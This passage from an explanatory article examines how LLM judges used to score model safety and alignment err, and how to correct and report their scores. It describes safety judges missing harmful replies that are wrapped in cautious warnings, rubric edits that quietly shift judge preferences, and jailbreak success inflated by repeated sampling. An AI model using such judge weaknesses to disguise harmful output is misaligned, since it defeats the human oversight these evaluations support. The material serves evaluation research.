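An operator can ask several models and take the majority verdict or the average score. This works when the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The chance that at least two are right is

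$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

so the panel is right about 90% of the time. Now suppose that a pair has a well-formatted wrong answer and each judge is right only 40% of the time. The same formula gives

$$0.4^3 + 3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 = 0.352$$

and the panel does worse than any of its members. When most judges lean the wrong way, voting makes the error more certain.

Averaging scores has a similar limit. If each of $n$ judges has random errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

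$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, even an enormous panel only halves the variance. Averaging doesn't reduce a constant bias that all the judges share. If every judge adds half a point for headings, the average also rises by half a point. Soumik found a preference for markdown in judges from Google, Anthropic and Meta, so a panel with one judge from each company would probably also prefer markdown.

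Judges seem to fail on the same items. In Li, Miao and colleagues' data, GPT-6 matched the label on only 9.6% of the 311 items where at least 10 of 13 other judges disagreed with the label. A majority vote would have gone against the label on all 311.

But when a whole panel contradicts a label, the label may be wrong. In a test of whether answers matched the evidence, the researchers reviewed 26 answers where both JEV and GPT-6 had contradicted the label. The label was wrong in 24 of them. An operator can't tell from a unanimous vote alone whether the judges share a bias or are right.

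Having models discuss their judgments doesn't reliably solve the problem either. ChatEval, an early system in which several models debate before giving a verdict, scored 34.0% on JudgeBench, well below a single GPT-4o judge.

A cheaper way to combine judges is to call the second only when the first has low confidence. Li, Miao and colleagues accepted JEV's verdict when its probability, averaged over both orders, was at least 0.9, and otherwise used GPT-6's. On 1,610 new pairs, this method was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. The method relies on the first judge having low confidence when it is wrong, which happens less often when style is misleading. Among JEV's confident verdicts on RM-Bench, 1.5% were wrong on easy pairs and 7.9% on hard ones.

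### What an itemised rubric leaves open

An itemised rubric replaces one broad question with several narrow ones. This helps when someone can check each item, as with the expert-written criteria in PRBench. It helps less when the judge still has to combine the items into an overall verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues found that judges' overall verdicts often depart from their own scores on the individual criteria.

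*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 judges to compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and specificity. It excluded two judges for severe position bias. When the remaining 19 disagreed about which answer was better overall, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one example, they split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, but all found the same plan more specific.

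The researchers estimated how much each attribute counted by fitting a logistic regression to each judge's overall verdicts. The weights were stable for each judge but differed between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. If a rubric lists both qualities without ranking them, the judge decides which matters more.

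The judges' average agreement was high, but they agreed less often about factual accuracy. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. Setting the weights therefore can't solve the whole problem, because the judges also disagree about the facts.

Cao and colleagues then kept each judge's attribute comparisons and learned new weights from existing preference labels. Average agreement with labels not used in the fitting rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. With the same six attributes, this method beat a written rubric for three of four judges and tied for the fourth. Part of the gain came from RM-Bench, where clear differences in style made the labels easy to predict, and without it the average gain was 4 points. The method also needs labels that reflect the right priorities.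 The preferred answers tended to be more verbose in one dataset and less verbose in another, so an operator who chose the wrong dataset would build the wrong preference into the judge.

### When the wording changes the verdict

A more detailed rubric has more wording that can influence the judge. In the safety tests by Zhou, Ye and colleagues, a stricter prompt made GPT-4o-mini much harder to fool, but such changes can also make a judge less accurate. *When Rubrics Backfire* (2026) describes rubric edits that looked like natural refinements, kept the same criteria and passed standard validation. With the edited rubrics, judges performed as well as before on benchmarks, but their accuracy fell by up to 27.9% on particular target domains. The paper calls this rubric-induced preference drift, because the edits push the judge's preferences in a consistent direction.

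An average can hide such a change. If one subject makes up 5% of a validation set and accuracy on it falls by 28 points, overall accuracy falls by only 1.4 points. The 27.9% figure is the worst case, so most edits presumably do less damage. But the effect can outlast the rubric, because models trained on preferences labeled by the drifting judges picked up the bias.

Even the numbers on a scale can affect the result. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had seven judges score answers on an ordinary scale, where 5 might mean excellent, and again on a reversed scale, where 1 meant excellent. The descriptions of each level stayed the same. The researchers then converted the reversed scores back, which on a five-point scale means subtracting them from 6. A judge that followed the descriptions would give the same result both times, apart from random variation.

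They measured that variation by running the ordinary scale twice. The effect of reversal is the agreement between those two runs minus the agreement between the ordinary and reversed scales. The table shows results for four of the judges on SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries.

| Judge | Same scale twice | Ordinary and reversed scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 points |
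| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 points |

Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the difference exceeded 2 points in 30 of 35 cases, though five of those 30 differences could be due to chance. Gemma repeated its own scores almost perfectly but was among the judges most affected by the reversal, so a judge's consistency was a poor guide to whether it followed the rubric.

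Most judges were least affected when checking whether a summary's claims matched its source, and most affected when rating broader qualities such as coherence and relevance. Having something to check against may help here too, but of the abilities BiGGen-Bench tests, safety was the second most affected, even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

Averaging the scores from both directions is a simple remedy, but it requires running the judge twice. Where the right choice was known, it raised accuracy in 17 of 21 combinations of judge and benchmark, by at most about 3 points, and lowered it in two. Some of the improvement may come from breaking ties, because averaged scores are less likely to be equal.

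## How should a judged alignment score be checked and reported?

An operator who can't remove a judge's errors can still measure them by having people label some of the same replies. Unlike style control, this doesn't require anyone to guess which feature misleads the judge. If a cautious tone makes the judge miss harmful replies, comparing its labels with the human ones will reveal the misses. The method fails if the tone also misleads the people.

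### Correcting a harmful rate

Two numbers describe a safety judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that the judge labels harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless replies that it labels harmless. The harmful rate it reports combines the harmful replies it catches with its false alarms:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\text{true rate})$$

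Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. People label a sample of replies, the operator calculates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from these labels, and the formula then corrects the rate for the whole test.

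The correction matters a lot when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and a model gives harmful replies 2% of the time. In 1,000 replies, the judge catches 18 of the 20 harmful ones but also flags 49 of the 980 harmless ones, so it reports a rate of 6.7%. If the developer halves the true rate to 1%, the reported rate falls only to about 5.9%. When more than a third of the replies are harmful, the same judge underestimates the rate.

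### When two models share a correction

Measuring the judge's errors once and using the same correction for every model saves money on human labels, but it can make one model look safer than another when it isn't.

Suppose Model A and Model B both give harmful replies 20% of the time. People label 500 replies from each model and find 100 harmful ones in each set. The judge flags 90 of Model A's harmful replies. It flags only 72 of Model B's, because Model B writes more cautiously and surrounds its harmful replies with warnings. For each model, the judge also wrongly flags 20 of the 400 harmless replies.

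| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True harmful rate | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Rate the judge reports | 22.0% | 18.4% |
| Corrected with Model A's error rates | 20.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrected with the model's own error rates | 20.0% | 20.0% |

The shared correction makes the comparison worse by widening the false gap from 3.6 points to 4.2. This happens because the formula divides every difference between observed rates by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.85 for Model A. Judging more replies wouldn't help, since it would only make the operator more confident in the wrong figure of 15.8%. The operator has to measure the judge's errors separately for each model.

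Lee and colleagues' method allows the same correction to be used across models if the judge's errors depend only on whether a reply is really harmful. This assumption is doubtful for at least some judges. For example, an opening refusal misled GPT-4o-mini far more often when it judged Vicuna-13B's replies than when it judged the GPT models' replies.

A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still compare them unfairly, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. In their example, the true success rate of attacks is 50% on both AI systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But the judge is more likely to label a reply harmful when it comes from one of the systems, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. They cite a similar problem with real judges, which often misclassified a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as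 harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models.

A small sample of labels may not reveal such a difference. If people labelled 200 replies from each model in the example instead of 500, they would find only about 40 harmful ones per model. The operator would then detect the gap between 0.90 and 0.72 only a little more than half the time.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine many judge verdicts with a few human labels. The operator takes the judge's average over a large set of replies, then adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts on the smaller labelled set. With $N$ judged replies and $n$ labelled ones, the estimate is

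$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{judge}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\text{human}_j - \text{judge}_j)$$

Suppose the judge flags 18.4% of 10,000 replies from Model B. Of the 500 labelled replies, people find 100 harmful and the judge flags 92, so the judge's rate is 1.6 points too low. Adding 1.6 to 18.4 gives 20.0%. The same calculation works for average marks out of 10, and for win rates if people have labelled which replies they prefer.

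A poor judge's verdicts can add more noise than information. A refined version called PPI++ therefore gives the verdicts a weight, which falls towards zero when they correlate only weakly with the human labels. The estimate is then close to the average of the human labels alone.

PPI++ also makes better use of the labels than the Rogan–Gladen formula does. With 500 human labels and an unlimited number of judged replies, the margin of error for Model B would be about 3.7 points with the Rogan–Gladen formula and 2.5 with PPI++. It would be 3.5 with the human labels alone, so using the Rogan–Gladen formula would be slightly worse than ignoring the judge.

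*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared these methods on MMLU-Pro, where the true gap between models can be calculated from the answer key. LLM judges marked answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, as correct or incorrect. The table shows Gemma's apparent lead, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Subject | True lead | Raw verdicts | Shared correction | PPI++ with separate labels |
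|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |

In biology, the raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error much larger. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead. Its 95% interval, from 5.9 to 23.7 points, narrowly missed the true value. The Rogan–Gladen formula with separate error rates gave a useless interval more than 100 points wide.

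Fiedler recommends checking Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, before trusting any correction. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when judging Qwen's answers but only 0.09 when judging Gemma's. When J is that low, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result.

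A large difference in J between models is a good reason not to share a correction, but a small difference doesn't make a shared correction safe. In maths, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a false lead of 8.9 points. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, J is exactly 0.6 for both systems. A report should therefore give sensitivity and specificity separately.

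### How many human labels can a judge save?

A judge often can't replace most of the human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, even the best unbiased correction can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many replies the judge reads.

The saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. With the best correction, $n$ human labels are worth at most

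$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without a judge. Dorner and colleagues show that $\rho^2$ can't exceed 0.5 when the judge's rate of correct verdicts is no higher than the model's rate of good answers. The labels are then worth at most twice as many.

This limit is a serious problem for safety tests, where a good answer is a safe reply and most models reply safely nearly all the time. If 98% of a model's replies are safe, the limit applies unless the judge is right more than 98% of the time. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 would be right about 95% of the time. Combining its verdicts with 1,000 human labels would be only as informative as having about 1,290 human labels. Most of the replies it flags would be false alarms, so its verdicts would be little help in estimating how often the model misbehaves.

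In practice, judges often saved fewer labels than the limit allows. Dorner and colleagues used leading 2024 models as judges on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. The judges' verdicts more than doubled the value of the labels only when grading Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts never doubled the value of expert votes. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, but not enough to exceed the limit for a model stronger than the judge.

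The proof doesn't rule out a larger reduction in the number of labels needed when judging is much easier than the task. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, it could cut the number of labels needed by up to a factor of four. Judging may be much easier for a judge with a reference answer or for a specialised safety judge. Newer judges are more accurate, but the models they grade have also improved, and the reduction depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the model's.

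Dorner and colleagues show why a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. A judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time could, in the worst case, score one model 15 points too high and another 15 points too low. Without knowing more about the judge's errors, an operator could trust the order of two models only if their scores were more than 30 points apart. Real errors are rarely so one-sided, but Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on MMLU, still put the ten best models badly out of order.

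Rare misbehaviour also makes the judge's sensitivity hard to measure. If a model is harmful 2% of the time, a random sample of 500 replies would contain only about ten harmful ones. The operator can have people label extra replies that the judge flagged, but must then give those replies less weight in the calculation. Otherwise, the harmful replies that the judge flagged would count too much relative to those it missed, and the judge's sensitivity would look too high.

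### Are the scores comparable in the first place?

Even with a perfect judge, a comparison is unfair if the tests differ. Chouldechova and colleagues examined attack success rates, which measure how often attempts to break a model's safety rules succeed. They found that published comparisons sometimes gave one attack method far more chances than another.

An attack called Generation Exploitation, for example, had a reported success rate of 89% against Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for an existing attack, GCG. But Generation Exploitation generated 392 replies to each request and picked the most promising one, while GCG generated one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting a harmful reply, 392 attempts have a 98% chance of getting at least one.

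Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone could achieve. They gave 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack and sampled 50 replies to each, at a setting that makes replies more random. The judge counted at least one reply as harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier evaluation with a different judge, the most successful of 17 attacks had reached 88% with about as many attempts.

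Some of those 160 requests weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and only one of ten requests about political activities would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy if a model had complied. If the judge and the human labellers both count any helpful reply to such a request as harmful, they will agree perfectly, but the score will be meaningless. The labellers need a written definition of harm that is more specific than "the model complied".

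### Guidance from 2026

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing LLM judges. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the guidance recommends scoring the same output several times, measuring the judge's agreement with human experts, corrected for chance, and using more than one judge. The guidance also suggests having a separate judge score each criterion, to limit halo effects.

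Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, can expose a judge that is too lenient. If 95 of 100 replies are harmless and a judge labels all 100 harmless, it agrees with people 95% of the time but has a kappa of 0. Kappa isn't enough for comparing models, though. In the example with Models A and B, it would be 0.82 for Model A and 0.69 for Model B. Both values would usually count as good agreement, but the judge would still make Model B look safer than it is.

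Google recommends scoring each output with at least two different models and comparing the results. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, adds that a panel should give less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. But judges may agree because they share a bias or because they are right, and only human labels or an answer key can show which.

A few human labels may also be more useful than many extra judges. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project at the National University of Singapore, used five human-labelled datasets to estimate each judge's error rates. This reduced the largest error to 1.2%, about half that of the best panel of 14 models. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tested prediction-powered inference and a similar method on four sets of short texts. On average, both came closer to the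 reference results than a few expert labels did alone.

The operator shouldn't measure the judge's errors on the same labels used to improve it, because the judge will look more accurate on examples that shaped its prompt. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* advises refining the prompt on human-labelled examples and then testing the judge on new inputs.

A judge's errors can also vary by subject, as they did between disinformation and malware, so a correction based on one mix of subjects may be wrong for another. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and can use different rates for different kinds of output.

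### What to report

A report of a judged alignment score should include:

- The exact version of the judge, its settings and its full prompt. As Zhang found, rewording the prompt alone can change a harmful rate substantially.
- The number of human labels for each model, how the operator chose the replies, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity with their margins of error. The raw and corrected scores should both appear, so that readers can see how much depends on the correction. For a win rate or an average mark, the equivalent is the average gap between the judge and people for each model.
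- The judge's noise floor, so that readers can tell whether changed verdicts reflect more than chance.
- Scores for the same replies after a change in presentation, such as an added disclaimer or the removal of markdown. Style bias varied widely between Soumik's judges, so a test of one judge can't vouch for another.
- A separate score for each criterion, preferably from separate requests. The overall verdict may not follow from these scores, as Feuer, Tseng and colleagues found, and can hide a loss of accuracy behind a gain in style.
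- At least one measure with ground truth, such as an answer key or a program that checks whether the model followed an instruction. Even a score corrected with human labels will reward style if the people share the judge's preference for it.
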